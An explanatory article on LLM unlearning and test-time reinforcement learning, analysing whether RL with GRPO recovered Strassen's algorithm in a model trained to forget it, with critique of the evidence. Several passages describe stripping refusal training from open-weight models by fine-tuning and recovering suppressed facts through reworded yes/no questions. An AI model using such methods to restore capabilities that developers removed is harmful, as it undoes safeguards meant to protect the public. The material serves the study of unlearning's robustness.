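# Test-time reinforcement learning on models whose capabilities were removed by unlearning

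## How capabilities are removed, and how a finished model can still be trained

Unlearning is further training meant to make a language model lose some chosen knowledge or capability while keeping the rest. A developer might use it before releasing a model, for example to remove knowledge that would help somebody build a weapon. But anyone with a copy of the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its outputs, can continue training it. One way is test-time reinforcement learning (test-time RL), which updates a finished model's weights by reinforcement learning on the same problems the user wants solved. *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?* (Zhao, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reported that a small model that had unlearned Strassen's algorithm, a fast way to multiply matrices, produced it again after test-time RL, with a detailed hint in the prompt. The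 implications of such a result for unlearning depend on how unlearning changed the weights and on what the later training had available.

### The unlearning objective

Developers may want to remove memorised personal data, copyrighted text or knowledge that facilitates malicious activity from a model (Qiu, Tan and colleagues, 2025, *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models*). The clean way to do this would be to delete the documents containing that material and train a new model on the rest. This is far too expensive for a large language model, so the retrained model serves mostly as an ideal for unlearning, which should produce a model that behaves as though it had never been trained on those documents.

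Developers who publish a model's weights have another reason to use unlearning. They also train models to refuse dangerous requests, but *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* (Proud and Fram, 2026) points out that this leaves the capability in place, so an attacker who holds the weights can strip the refusal with a small fine-tuning run or a single edit. If unlearning really deleted the capability, the attacker would have little to recover after stripping the refusal.

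Most methods start from two collections of examples. The forget set holds material about the target, and the retain set holds material that the model should go on handling well. Training then adjusts the weights, written θ, to make a single quantity as small as possible:

$$L_{\text{unlearn}}(\theta) = L_{\text{forget}}(\theta; D_{\text{forget}}) + \lambda \, L_{\text{retain}}(\theta; D_{\text{retain}})$$

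The forget loss is low when the model no longer produces the target material, and the retain loss is low when the model still does well on everything else. The number λ sets the balance between the two losses. A smaller λ leads to more forgetting but also more damage to the model's other abilities.

A simple forget loss is gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training to make the text in the forget set less likely. Used alone, it tends to hurt the whole model because, as Qiu and colleagues note, much of that text has nothing to do with the target knowledge. The retain loss, which is meant to limit this damage, can be ordinary training on the retain set or a penalty on drifting from the original model's output probabilities.

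Zhao and colleagues used a less direct forget loss. They had the model answer questions about the target algorithm and used a second language model to judge the answers. An answer was rewarded only if it revealed nothing about the algorithm, contained no garbled algorithm names and was readable. To measure forgetting, they wrote separate multiple-choice and open-ended questions, called probes, and again had a judge read both the reasoning and the final answer. The forgetting rate is the share of probes on which the judge finds no knowledge of the target. For Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, the strongest of their three models, the rate was 0% before unlearning and averaged 99.8% across ten unlearned versions, each trained to forget a different algorithm.

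Unlearning did not fully preserve the model's other abilities. The same model's score on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, fell from 55.2 to an average of 50.3, and its score on the AIME25 mathematics competition fell from 81.3 to 77.0. Zhao and colleagues describe this performance as stable, which seems fair for most purposes, but any later experiment starts with a model that is slightly weaker overall as well as missing one algorithm.

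### Suppression and removal

A forgetting rate of 100% describes a model's answers to a certain set of questions. *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for unlearning, points out that methods that change the weights rely on the assumption that answers to held-out questions are enough to show what knowledge is left. But the same answers can result from removal, which takes the knowledge out of the weights, or from suppression, which leaves it there and stops the model from using it.

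Proud and Fram trained two copies of Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, to refuse geography questions. Both copies refused all 159 held-out questions, such as "What is the capital of Canada?" A weaker model then proposed candidate answers (Toronto, Vancouver and Ottawa, say), and Proud and Fram put each candidate to the refusing models as a yes-or-no question. When the true answer was among the candidates, the refusing models leaned most strongly towards "yes" on it 90.8% of the time, compared with 96.2% for an untouched Qwen3-8B. Recovering these answers required only a change in the form of the question, with no further training.

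This figure leaves out the questions for which the weaker model never proposed the right answer. Over all 159 questions, the refusing models' picks were right 83.7% of the time, slightly worse than the weaker model's own majority answer at 85.2%. So an attacker would have gained nothing from this method. The result is still strong evidence that the facts remain in the weights, because it is hard to see how the two models could otherwise sort true capitals from false ones so well.

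Suppression could be expected in these copies because they had learned to refuse, but Proud and Fram got a similar result with representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which scrambles the model's internal activations on the target material. In their eight deepest edits, accuracy at ranking the true completion above the alternatives fell to between 0.47 and 0.60, yet the true answer could still be identified with the yes-or-no questions for every fact they evaluated. All 24 of their RMU configurations on these facts also exceeded their limits for damage to other abilities. None of the methods they tried removed a capability both selectively and durably.

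*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, distinguishes three degrees of unlearning, from lowest to highest: behavioural suppression, weakened internal representations and true forgetting. It places most gradient-based methods in the lowest degree and calls true forgetting an open challenge. Another survey, *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026), concludes that stronger suppression does not necessarily mean better removal.

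This worry applies closely to the work of Zhao and colleagues, who rewarded the model for not revealing an algorithm. A model that retains the algorithm can score just as well on this reward as one that does not. They also began the unlearning by fine-tuning the model on refusal-style answers, and they concede that their procedure does not certify full erasure.

*Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) argues that a model can often reconstruct a fact it no longer recalls by reasoning from related knowledge that unlearning left intact, and proposes removing the supporting facts as well. For an algorithm, this would mean removing much of the model's knowledge of mathematics and programming, which nobody wants to do. If the model later produces the algorithm again, that alone does not show whether the weights had retained it or the model worked it out again.

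### Reinforcement learning and GRPO

The usual way to teach a finished model is supervised fine-tuning, which makes the model more likely to produce the worked answers it is given. Reinforcement learning needs no worked answers. The model makes complete attempts at a problem, called rollouts, each rollout is scored, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The score often comes from a checker, a program that grades a rollout without help from the model, such as a test suite with a time limit. This matters for unlearning because a person who lacks the missing knowledge may still be able to write a checker. For example, someone who doesn't know Strassen's algorithm can test whether a program multiplies matrices correctly and quickly.

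A score alone is not enough to train on, since a reward of 1 might be excellent on a hard problem and unremarkable on an easy one. Older algorithms estimate the expected reward with a second model of about the same size. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, drops the second model and compares attempts at the same problem with one another:

1. Sample a group of G rollouts from the current model for one prompt.
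2. Score each rollout, giving rewards r₁ to r_G.
3. Subtract the group's average reward μ from each reward.
4. Divide the result by the group's standard deviation σ, a measure of how much the rewards differ. This gives each rollout its advantage, $A_i = (r_i - \mu)/\sigma$.
5. Update the weights so that every token (word fragment) in a rollout with a positive advantage becomes more likely, and every token in a rollout with a negative one less likely, in proportion to the advantage.

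The updated model then produces a new group, and the cycle repeats. The update usually includes clipping, which limits how far one batch can move any token's probability, and a penalty for drifting too far from a reference copy of the model.

Take a group of 16 in which one rollout passes the checker (reward 1) and 15 fail (reward 0). The average is 1/16, or 0.0625, and the standard deviation is √15/16, or about 0.242. The success gets an advantage of (1 − 0.0625)/0.242, about +3.87, and each failure gets (0 − 0.0625)/0.242, about −0.26. The 15 small pushes down balance the one large push up. (Software that computes the standard deviation with G − 1 in place of G gives 3.75 and −0.25.)

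If all 16 rollouts fail, their average score is zero and so is every difference from it. Every rollout then has an advantage of zero, and the checker's verdicts do not change the weights. This holds even if one rollout had the right idea and a bug in its last line, because the checker gave it the same zero as the others.

| Successes in 16 | Average | Standard deviation | Advantage of a success | Advantage of a failure |
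|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | (none) | 0 |
| 1 | 0.0625 | 0.242 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1 | −1 |
| 16 | 1 | 0 | 0 | (none) |

A group with one success in 16 has a smaller multiplier on its update than an evenly split group, even though the success itself has an advantage of +3.87. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, proved that with right-or-wrong rewards the whole group's update equals σ times the difference between the average direction of the correct rollouts and that of the incorrect ones. The multiplier for one success in 16 is therefore 0.242, about half that of an even split. Dividing by σ still helps rare successes. Without the division, as in Dr. GRPO, the multiplier is σ², which for one success in 16 is less than a quarter of its value for an even split. The textbook *Reinforcement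 Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this as a drawback of dropping the division, since a few right answers among many wrong ones may be a valuable signal.

Groups with no signal are common. Bay and Yearick calculated from measured success rates on about 215,000 mathematics problems that 44% of groups of eight answers would be all correct or all wrong. In ordinary training this mainly wastes computation. *DAPO* (2025), a widely used variant of GRPO, discards such groups and samples other prompts until the batch is full, but a run on a single problem can't do this because it has no other prompts.

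Zhao and colleagues had the same problem during unlearning. At the start, almost every answer revealed the target algorithm and scored zero, so GRPO had little to learn from. They addressed this by fine-tuning the model on refusals, which produced some rewarded answers for GRPO to reinforce.

GRPO also gives a correct guess the same advantage as a correct chain of reasoning, as Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO*. On a multiple-choice question with four options, blind guessing yields four correct rollouts in 16 on average. Guessing a whole program that passes a thorough test suite is much less likely, so programming problems are less affected, although a faulty program is still rewarded if the tests miss its errors.

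### Pass@1 and pass@k

Whether a group contains any success at all depends on two numbers, the model's chance p of solving the problem in one attempt and the number of attempts. The first is pass@1. The chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is pass@k. If the attempts are independent, all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

If a model solves a problem one time in twenty (p = 0.05), a group of 16 rollouts (k = 16) has about a 56% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁶) of containing at least one success, giving GRPO something to learn from. At p = 0.001 the chance drops to 1.6%, though a batch of 512 rollouts would still contain a success about 40% of the time. At p = 0 the chance is zero for every k.

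For an unlearned capability, it matters most whether p, the probability of success on each attempt, is tiny or zero, and this is hard to measure. A model with p = 0.01 will fail 128 times in a row about 28% of the time, so a measured success rate of zero does not rule out a capability that more sampling or training would find.

Two details of measurement are easy to get wrong. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) showed that putting a measured success rate into the formula underestimates pass@k. Its corrected estimator takes n samples, of which c are correct, and computes the chance that k of them drawn without replacement include a correct one:

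$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

With one success in 16 samples, the plain formula gives a pass@8 of 40% and the corrected one gives 50%. A benchmark's pass@k is the average of the pass@k values for its individual problems, as *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024) sets out. It can't be calculated from the benchmark's average pass@1 alone. If two problems both have p = 0.05, their average pass@16 is 56%. If one has p = 0 and the other has p = 0.1, their average pass@1 is the same, but their average pass@16 is 41%.

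### Training at test time

Test time is the stage after training, when a model is used on the problems people want solved. The weights are normally fixed by then, but test-time RL continues to update them. Its forms differ in what the model practises on and where the reward comes from. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja et al., 2026) trained a model on one problem at a time, with a checker that scored each solution. *Learning on the Job* (Hübotter, Diaz-Bone et al., 2025) had the model select a curriculum of related, checkable tasks from a large pool and trained it on those with GRPO. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang et al., 2025) used questions without known answers and rewarded each rollout for agreeing with the majority of the others.

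There are many other ways to spend computing power on a hard problem, and most of them leave the model frozen, meaning that its weights stay as they are however many attempts or hints it gets. One can sample thousands of rollouts and keep the best. One can let the model reason at greater length, or put a hint in the prompt. One can also feed earlier attempts and their scores back to it: AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, stores past solutions and builds new prompts out of them. The prompt then gets better while the weights stay the same. *Evolving in Thought Space* (2026) draws the line in the same place, between systems that use a checker's feedback only to select candidates and write prompts and systems that also use it to update parameters. (Its own method does some of each, training a small model to propose changes while a larger frozen one carries them out.)

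The two approaches can give similar results. Hübotter and colleagues found that, in several domains, test-time RL brought Qwen3-8B, limited to about 8,000 tokens per answer, close to the performance of the same model reasoning over 30,000 tokens with no weight updates. The approaches are also easy to combine, since a model can be trained on a prompt that already contains a hint. This makes it easy to credit the training with a result that the hint or the number of attempts would have achieved alone. Yuksekgonul and colleagues controlled for the number of attempts by giving the frozen model as many as the trained one. Their runs had 50 steps of 512 rollouts, so they compared the trained model with the best of 25,600 samples from the frozen one.

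Because they wanted the single best solution rather than good average performance, they replaced GRPO's formula. They calculated each rollout's advantage by dividing the exponential of its reward by the average of that exponential across the group, then subtracting 1. This pushes harder towards the very best attempts. But if every rollout scores zero, every ratio is 1 and every advantage is again zero, leaving only the penalty for drifting away from the original model. Their continuous rewards, such as one divided by a program's running time, separate good solutions from better ones but don't solve this problem, because solutions that fail the validity checks all score zero.

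Test-time reinforcement learning changes the model's weights, although descriptions of such experiments sometimes speak of "a fixed model". "Fixed" refers to the starting point, the weights θ₀ that are the same for everyone who downloads the released model. The weights are θ₁ after the first update and θ₂ after the second, so rollouts at step 50 come from a model that differs from the released one. Yuksekgonul and colleagues made their updates with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights untouched and trains a small set of additional ones. This still counts as changing the model's weights, because the combined model computes something different from the original.

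If a frozen model succeeds on its ten-thousandth attempt, the released weights already gave it a nonzero chance of success. When only the trained model succeeds, the released weights provided the starting point, and the rest came from the reward signal, the prompt and the training run. Such training doesn't require unusual resources. Yuksekgonul and colleagues estimate that one of their runs cost around 500 dollars, on an open model with about 120 billion parameters.

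## Strassen's algorithm recovered after unlearning

Zhao and colleagues reported their test-time RL experiment in the first version of their paper, posted in April 2026. (Their October 2026 revision measures recovery without updating the weights.) They took a four-billion-parameter model that had unlearned Strassen's algorithm and gave it a matrix multiplication task with a step-by-step description of the algorithm. The model failed in all 128 trials. They then trained it on the same task by reinforcement learning, and within 30 training steps it had written correct code for five of the task's eight variants. The same training did not recover any of the four other algorithms they tried.

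### Seven multiplications instead of eight

The ordinary way to multiply two n × n matrices is to compute each of the n² entries of the result as a sum of n products, which takes n³ multiplications. Splitting each matrix into four square blocks doesn't reduce that number by itself. If A has blocks $a$ and $b$ in its top row and $c$ and $d$ below them, and B has $e$ and $f$ above $g$ and $h$, the top left block of the product is $ae + bg$. The other three blocks also need two block products each, for a total of eight.

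In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven:

$$
\begin{aligned}
P_1 &= (a+d)(e+h) \\
P_2 &= (c+d)\,e \\
P_3 &= a\,(f-h) \\
P_4 &= d\,(g-e) \\
P_5 &= (a+b)\,h \\
P_6 &= (c-a)(e+f) \\
P_7 &= (b-d)(g+h)
\end{aligned}
$$

Sums and differences of these seven products give the four blocks of the result:

$$
AB = \begin{pmatrix}
P_1+P_4-P_5+P_7 & P_3+P_5 \\
P_2+P_4 & P_1+P_3-P_2+P_6
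\end{pmatrix}
$$

The formulas can be checked with single numbers as blocks. Let A have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The seven products are 65, 35, −2, 8, 24, 22 and −30. The top left entry is 65 + 8 − 24 − 30 = 19, which matches the ordinary calculation, 1 × 5 + 2 × 7. A single wrong sign anywhere in the scheme makes the answer wrong, and the formulas are not easy to guess.

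The saving grows with the size of the matrices because each of the seven products is itself a multiplication of smaller matrices, so the program can apply the same trick again. For n = 1,024 (2¹⁰), it can halve the matrices ten times and use 7¹⁰ multiplications of single numbers, about 282 million, where the ordinary method needs 8¹⁰, about 1,074 million. In general, the number of multiplications grows as n^2.807 (the exponent is log₂ 7) rather than n³.

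However, Strassen's scheme needs 18 block additions and subtractions per level, compared with four in the ordinary block method. If the program splits all the way down to single numbers, it does about 1.97 billion arithmetic operations at n = 1,024, compared with 2.15 billion for the ordinary method, a saving of only 8%. Practical programs therefore stop splitting at a moderate block size and multiply the small blocks in the ordinary way. Somebody who has the seven formulas still has to choose that cutoff, handle sizes that don't halve evenly and keep the overhead of the recursion down, because a careless Strassen program can easily be slower than a good ordinary one.

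### How the model unlearned the algorithm

The model was Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, which reasons at length before it answers. Unlearning began with a "cold start", the fine-tuning on refusals that gives GRPO some rewarded answers to work with. To produce the refusals, Zhao and colleagues took questions that mention the target algorithm and replaced its name with a random string. The original model replied, in its own style, that it did not know of such an algorithm. They then put the real name back into both the question and the reply, which gave them about 3,000 examples of the model denying any knowledge of, say, Strassen's algorithm.

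The GRPO stage used the judge's reward described earlier and a much smaller set of questions, 40 to 60 for each algorithm in the revised paper. Some questions named the algorithm and asked how it works or what it is used for. Others described a situation where the algorithm would help, to see whether the model would bring it up. The revised paper's procedure also starts the model's reply with "Okay, I remember it:", so that the model has to avoid the subject even after that opening, rather than merely learning to open with a refusal.

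The revised paper reports a 100% forgetting rate for the Strassen-unlearned model on the forgetting probes. The April figure must have been similar, since an average of 99.8% over ten algorithms means no single rate was below about 97%. The model's other abilities held up fairly well. In the revised paper, its AIME25 score barely changed, at 81.1, while its LiveCodeBench score fell by 6.3 points to 48.9. The LiveCodeBench score matters more here because the model was about to be tested on programming.

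Any answer that set out Strassen's method scored zero under this reward, so the training discouraged the model from writing the method down as well as from remembering it. The example in the revised paper's judge instructions, which concerns Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm, makes this explicit. It counts a correct account of the core mechanism as knowledge even if the model presents it as a fresh derivation. A model trained in this way might therefore do badly at implementing Strassen's algorithm even if it still remembers the method.

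### The task and the hints

In the recovery test, the model had to write a program rather than an explanation. For each algorithm, Zhao and colleagues wrote eight variants of a problem that the algorithm solves, with running-time requirements meant to rule out the obvious slower methods. In the transcripts they print, the model submits a Python program, receives feedback on whether it failed and on which test case, along with a diagnosis written by a language model acting as verifier, and then tries again, for up to 30 rounds.

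The prompt contained either no hint, a level-1 hint giving the general idea of the algorithm, or a level-2 hint describing it step by step. For Strassen's algorithm, the level-2 hint named the algorithm and included pseudocode with the seven products written out. With this hint, the unlearned model succeeded in none of its 128 trials.

The failure is striking because the prompt contained what unlearning was meant to take away. But zero successes in 128 trials is compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true success rate of up to 2.3%. If the trials were divided evenly, there were 16 per variant, and the true rate for any one variant could be up to 17% at the same confidence level.

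### Reward and training settings

For training, Zhao and colleagues say they followed the method of Yuksekgonul and colleagues, who trained a model on one hard problem at a time. They also used the same reward, which is 1/T for a correct program that runs in T seconds and zero for a failed one. They kept the level-2 hint in the prompt throughout training.

| Setting | Value in the April 2026 paper |
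|---|---|
| Reward | 1/T for a correct program, 0 for a failed one |
| Learning rate | 0.00001 |
| Batch size | 64 |
| Step limit | 30 |
| Rollouts per group | Not stated |
| Time limit for the Strassen task | Not stated |
| Criterion for success of a run | Not stated |
| Criterion for collapse of a run | Not stated |

The 1/T reward is in effect pass or fail early in training, and rewards only speed once every rollout passes. When one rollout in a group of four passes, it gets an advantage of +1.73 whether it ran in one second or in four, because GRPO divides by the spread of the rewards. Once all four pass, their rewards differ only by speed. If two programs take 1.3 seconds and two take 1.4 seconds, the faster two get +1 and the slower two get −1, although a gap of a tenth of a second could easily be timing noise. A run that continues after the model has learned to solve the problem is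 therefore partly training on noise.

Before the first success there is a more basic difficulty. With GRPO, a group in which every rollout scores zero produces no advantages, and this model had just failed 128 times. To get around this, Zhao and colleagues borrowed a technique from Nan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *NGRPO*, called Advantage Calibration. It adds one imaginary rollout with the maximum reward to each group before computing the average and the standard deviation. The imaginary rollout contributes no text to learn from, but it raises the average, so that real failures fall below it. In a group of G failures, each gets an advantage of

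$$A' = \frac{0 - r_{\max}/(G+1)}{r_{\max}\sqrt{G}/(G+1)} = -\frac{1}{\sqrt{G}}$$

which is about −0.35 for a group of eight and −0.25 for a group of 16. The maximum reward cancels out, which is convenient with a reward like 1/T that has no natural maximum.

So the weights can change even when every attempt fails. But the update only makes those attempts less likely, and it contains no information about what a correct program looks like. The probability taken from the failed attempts spreads over everything else the model could write, which makes its output more varied and may or may not make a correct program more likely. Nan and colleagues acknowledge that constantly lowering probabilities in this way can destabilise training, so they clip negative updates more tightly than positive ones.

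Their own evidence for the technique is encouraging but modest, and it comes from ordinary training on a large set of mathematics problems rather than from test-time training on a single problem. On AIME25, their model solved 60.0% of the problems at least once in 256 attempts, compared with 53.3% for a model trained with plain GRPO, a difference of two problems out of 30.

Advantage Calibration also affects how to interpret the Strassen result. With plain GRPO, the checker's rewards could not have changed the model until it produced a correct program, so its first success would have come more or less from the released weights. With calibration, failures also change the model, so a first success at step 10 comes after nine rounds of such changes.

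### Five variants out of eight

Zhao and colleagues report that, after training, the model wrote correct code for five of the eight variants, a success rate of 62.5%. This code ran in 1.35 seconds on average.

It is tempting to say that training raised the success rate from 0% to 62.5%, but the two figures count different things. The 0% is a share of trials and the 62.5% is a share of variants, each of which had a training run of its own. Put in the same terms, the frozen model solved zero variants out of eight with about 16 trials each, and the trained model solved five out of eight with far more attempts. If the batch size of 64 counts rollouts, a full run of 30 steps contains 1,920 of them. If it counts prompts, each with its own group of rollouts, the number is several times higher. (With groups of 16, the size the revised paper gives for the unlearning stage, it would be 30,720.)

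The extra attempts alone could explain the result, without any learning. If the frozen model had a 0.05% chance of passing per attempt on every variant, it would fail 128 times in a row on a given variant about 94% of the time. With 1,920 attempts per variant, it would solve a given one with probability 1 − 0.9995¹⁹²⁰, or about 62%. It would then solve 4.9 of the eight variants on average, almost exactly the number solved with training.

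This rough calculation treats a whole trial as a single attempt. If each of the up to 30 submissions in a trial counted separately, the frozen model could already have failed as many as 3,840 times. At a success rate of 0.05%, the probability of that many failures in a row is about 15%, which would make the explanation less plausible but still possible. Successive submissions within a trial tend to repeat the same approach, so the right count is probably between the number of trials and the number of submissions.

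It seems more likely than not that 30 steps of reinforcement learning on one problem, with a complete description of the solution in the prompt, made correct programs more common. The standard way to test this is to give the frozen model the same number of attempts, as Yuksekgonul and colleagues did for every problem they tried, but the April paper does not report that comparison.

The missing success criterion matters for the same reason. Yuksekgonul and colleagues point out that when the goal is one excellent solution, a model can have a very low average reward as long as it finds that solution once. If one passing rollout in one batch was enough to count a variant as recovered, the 62.5% is evidence that the model could find a correct program, but gives little indication of how reliably it could do so afterwards. A criterion such as "half of the batch passes" would support a much stronger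 conclusion.

The run time of 1.35 seconds could show that the programs use Strassen's method, but only if the reader also knows the size of the test matrices and how long a good ordinary program takes on them. Each level of splitting removes at most one eighth of the multiplications, so a time limit that separates the two methods must fall within a fairly narrow range. The revised paper makes this part of the test considerably stricter. It sets each time limit a tenth of a second above the running time of a reference program, and Zhao and colleagues read every accepted program by hand.

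Eight variants are too few to estimate the success rate precisely. Even if they were independent samples, five successes out of eight would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 25% to 92%. They are not fully independent, because all eight runs started from the same unlearned model, and another round of unlearning might have left a model whose capability was easier or harder to recover.

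### What the pooled reward curve can show

A reward curve could help show whether the model learned or got lucky. A frozen model with a 0.05% success rate would produce a passing program in about one of every 31 batches of 64. A program that runs in 1.35 seconds earns about 0.74, which adds 0.74/64, or roughly 0.012, to the batch average. An average of 0.1 would therefore take eight or nine passing programs in one batch, too many to be luck at that success rate. If one run's curve rose to that level and stayed there, that would be good evidence that the model had learned something.

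The height of the curve does not directly give the success rate, because the 1/T reward combines correctness and speed. An average reward of 0.37 could mean that half of the rollouts pass in 1.35 seconds or that all of them pass in 2.7 seconds.

The curve that Zhao and colleagues published has a further complication, since it pools the eight runs and these ended at different steps. The average at a late step then depends on what the plot does with runs that are already over. Take four invented runs, two of which succeed and stop early:

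| Run | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (succeeds at step 2) | 0.2 | 0.6 | ended | ended |
| B (succeeds at step 3) | 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | ended |
| C (no success) | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| D (no success) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Average if ended runs drop out** | 0.05 | 0.225 | 0.233 | 0.05 |
| **Average if ended runs keep their last value** | 0.05 | 0.225 | 0.325 | 0.325 |

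Both curves come from the same four runs, and the reward never decreased in any of them. With the first convention, the curve rises and then falls back to where it began, which could suggest that training worked for a while and then broke down. With the second, it rises and levels off, as it would for a model that has mastered the task.

Dropping runs can also make the average reward rise. Suppose five runs average 0.4 throughout, while three others stay at zero until someone declares them collapsed and ends them at step 10. The pooled average then rises from 0.25 to 0.4, though no run has improved. The definition of collapse determines which runs leave the average and when, but the paper doesn't give one. It does define "thought collapse", but that term refers to a frozen model whose answers get shorter and less thorough over the rounds of a trial. Stopping a run at its first success may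 also bias the final result, which is a separate problem.

A pooled curve is safest to read in its early steps, before any run has ended. After that, the average also depends on how ended runs are handled. Plotting eight separate lines, one per variant, each stopping where its run ended, would avoid this problem.

### What the training brought back

The hint stated all seven products, so the model didn't need to remember or rediscover them. The simplest explanation of the result is that reinforcement learning improved the model's ability to turn a described method into a correct and fast program. That skill, which the model lacked at the start, is different from recalling Strassen's algorithm and very different from inventing it.

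A result in the revised paper supports this reading. The original Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, with nothing unlearned, also solved the Strassen task in none of 128 trials without a hint, and in 38.3% of them with the step-by-step hint. Its answers to the forgetting probes showed that it knew of the algorithm, but it could not produce a passing program without being given the formulas. By this test, unlearning could only have destroyed the ability to implement the algorithm from a description. The test conditions changed between the two versions of the paper, so the 38.3% is not directly comparable with the April results, but it suggests that unlearning impaired this ability and that training restored at least part of it.

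Unlearning the algorithm may have made the model worse at following instructions for it in either of two ways. The model may have lost the knowledge it used to fill gaps in the hint or catch its own mistakes. Or it may have learned to avoid the subject. The hint contains the name "Strassen", and the model had been trained on about 3,000 examples of itself claiming ignorance in response to that name, then penalised for any accurate account of the method. If so, test-time RL mostly undid this avoidance by rewarding the opposite behaviour, and the case would be an example of reversing suppression, much like getting a model trained to refuse to answer. The published numbers do not distinguish between the two explanations. The 128 failed transcripts might, since a model that avoids the topic should fail differently from one that tries to follow the pseudocode and gets a sign wrong.

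If the model could still write the program when the hint was removed after training, that would not show that the knowledge was in the weights before the reinforcement learning began. Every rewarded rollout contained the seven products, copied from the prompt into working code, and GRPO makes the tokens of rewarded rollouts more likely. The model could therefore have learned the formulas from the hint during training.

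A better control would use a method that the model cannot have memorised. A change of basis turns Strassen's formulas into other valid schemes that also use seven products, most of which have probably never appeared in training text. One could give the unlearned model a hint describing one of these schemes, under an invented name, and run the same training. If the model succeeded about as often and as quickly as with the real Strassen hint, leftover memory would have contributed little. A much better result with the real hint would be fairly strong evidence that unlearning had left some knowledge of Strassen's algorithm in the model.

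The hint is also the main limitation of this result for someone trying to recover a removed capability from a released model. Whoever writes the hint must already know the algorithm, and the training gives them a working program. That program is of little use if the method itself is the secret, but more useful if the method is public and hard to carry out.

Zhao and colleagues have put the weights of a Strassen-unlearned Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 online, so anyone with a few GPUs could now run the missing controls. The one that needs the least compute would be to sample a couple of thousand programs per variant from the frozen model, with the same hint, and count how many pass.

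## Four algorithms that test-time RL did not bring back

Zhao and colleagues chose five settings for test-time RL, each pairing an algorithm with a hint level, because the unlearned model had never succeeded in any of them. Only the setting for Strassen's algorithm included a step-by-step hint. The other four gave the general idea of the algorithm or no hint, and training did not recover the algorithm in any of them.

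| Algorithm | Task | Hint | Correct before and after training | Mean run time before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moore Vote | Find the element that fills more than half of a list | None | 0%, 0% | (none) |
| Manacher | Find the longest palindrome in a string | General idea | 0%, 0% | (none) |
| Knuth-Morris-Pratt (KMP) | Find a pattern in a text | None | 100%, 100% | 2.12 s, 1.80 s |
| Prim | Find the cheapest set of links that connects every point in a network | General idea | 100%, 100% | 2.22 s, 1.77 s |

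### Correct but too slow

In the main results of the same April paper, the unlearned model scored 0% on KMP without a hint and on Prim with the general idea. These scores don't necessarily contradict the 100% figures, because a program succeeded in the main results only if it gave the right output within time and memory limits. The training results report correctness and run time separately, so a program that is correct but too slow can score 100% there and 0% in the main results.

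The training runs support this explanation. Zhao and colleagues set each run to stop when it succeeded, but the KMP and Prim runs continued for all 30 steps at a moderate reward and, in their words, "fail to cross the threshold for a correct solution". If correct output had been enough, these runs would have stopped almost immediately, so the threshold was presumably the time limit. Correct but slow programs would also earn a moderate reward, since the 1/T reward gives about 0.47 to a program that takes 2.12 seconds.

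Neither problem requires the algorithm the model had unlearned. A program can find a pattern by comparing it with the text at every position, and Kruskal's algorithm, which sorts the links by weight, solves the same problem as Prim's. The 100% result therefore shows that the model could solve the problems in some way, but it is not evidence that the model still had KMP or Prim.

Mean run times fell by 15% for KMP and 20% for Prim, so training may have improved speed here. The 1/T reward should have this effect when every rollout is correct. The improvement probably came from tidier code rather than a new algorithm. On inputs designed to defeat brute-force search, a switch to KMP should save far more than 15%. Zhao and colleagues don't report how much run times varied, so some of the difference could also be timing noise.

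### No first success

The zeros for Moore Vote and Manacher seem odd at first, because the problems these algorithms solve also have easy solutions. A program can find a majority element by counting the elements in a dictionary, and a palindrome by expanding outwards from each position in the string. A model that solves about half of LiveCodeBench can almost certainly write both programs.

The checker probably rejected the ordinary solutions to Moore Vote and Manacher outright. Moore Vote's main advantage is that it needs only one candidate and one counter, however long the list is, so a strict memory limit would rule out the ordinary solution, which uses a dictionary. Manacher's algorithm takes time proportional to the length of the string, whereas the simple method can take time proportional to the square of the length and may never finish a large test. If so, the ordinary solutions to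 KMP and Prim earned a moderate reward because they finished, while those to Moore Vote and Manacher earned nothing.

Whatever the cause, neither setting produced any positive reward, so GRPO had no successful attempts to reinforce, and Advantage Calibration could only push the model away from failed ones.

Bad luck alone can leave a run without a first success. Suppose the model has a one in a thousand chance of passing (p = 0.001), and each of 30 steps samples 16 rollouts. This gives 480 attempts, and the chance that at least one succeeds is

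$$1 - 0.999^{480} \approx 0.38$$

So 62% of such runs would end without a single success, even though the model was capable of one. With the April paper's batch size of 64, if that counts rollouts, the chance of at least one success rises from 38% to 85%. With the same batch size but p = 0.0001, it is only 17%.

Each setting had eight variants with one run each, so bad luck is a less plausible explanation. Zhao and colleagues ended the Moore Vote and Manacher runs early and don't state at which step. But even if every run stopped after ten steps of 64 rollouts, the eight runs for one algorithm would have made 5,120 attempts. If each attempt had a one in a thousand chance of success, the probability that all of them would fail is about 0.6%. The true chance was probably well below that one in a thousand, at least on average over the variants.

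*Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) calls problems of this kind the "dead zone" and proposes starting the model partway through a known solution. If the model is given enough of the solution, it succeeds often enough to learn, and in the final evaluation it has to start from the beginning. This might well work for Manacher's algorithm, but whoever runs the training must already have a solution, which was also true of the step-by-step hint for Strassen's.

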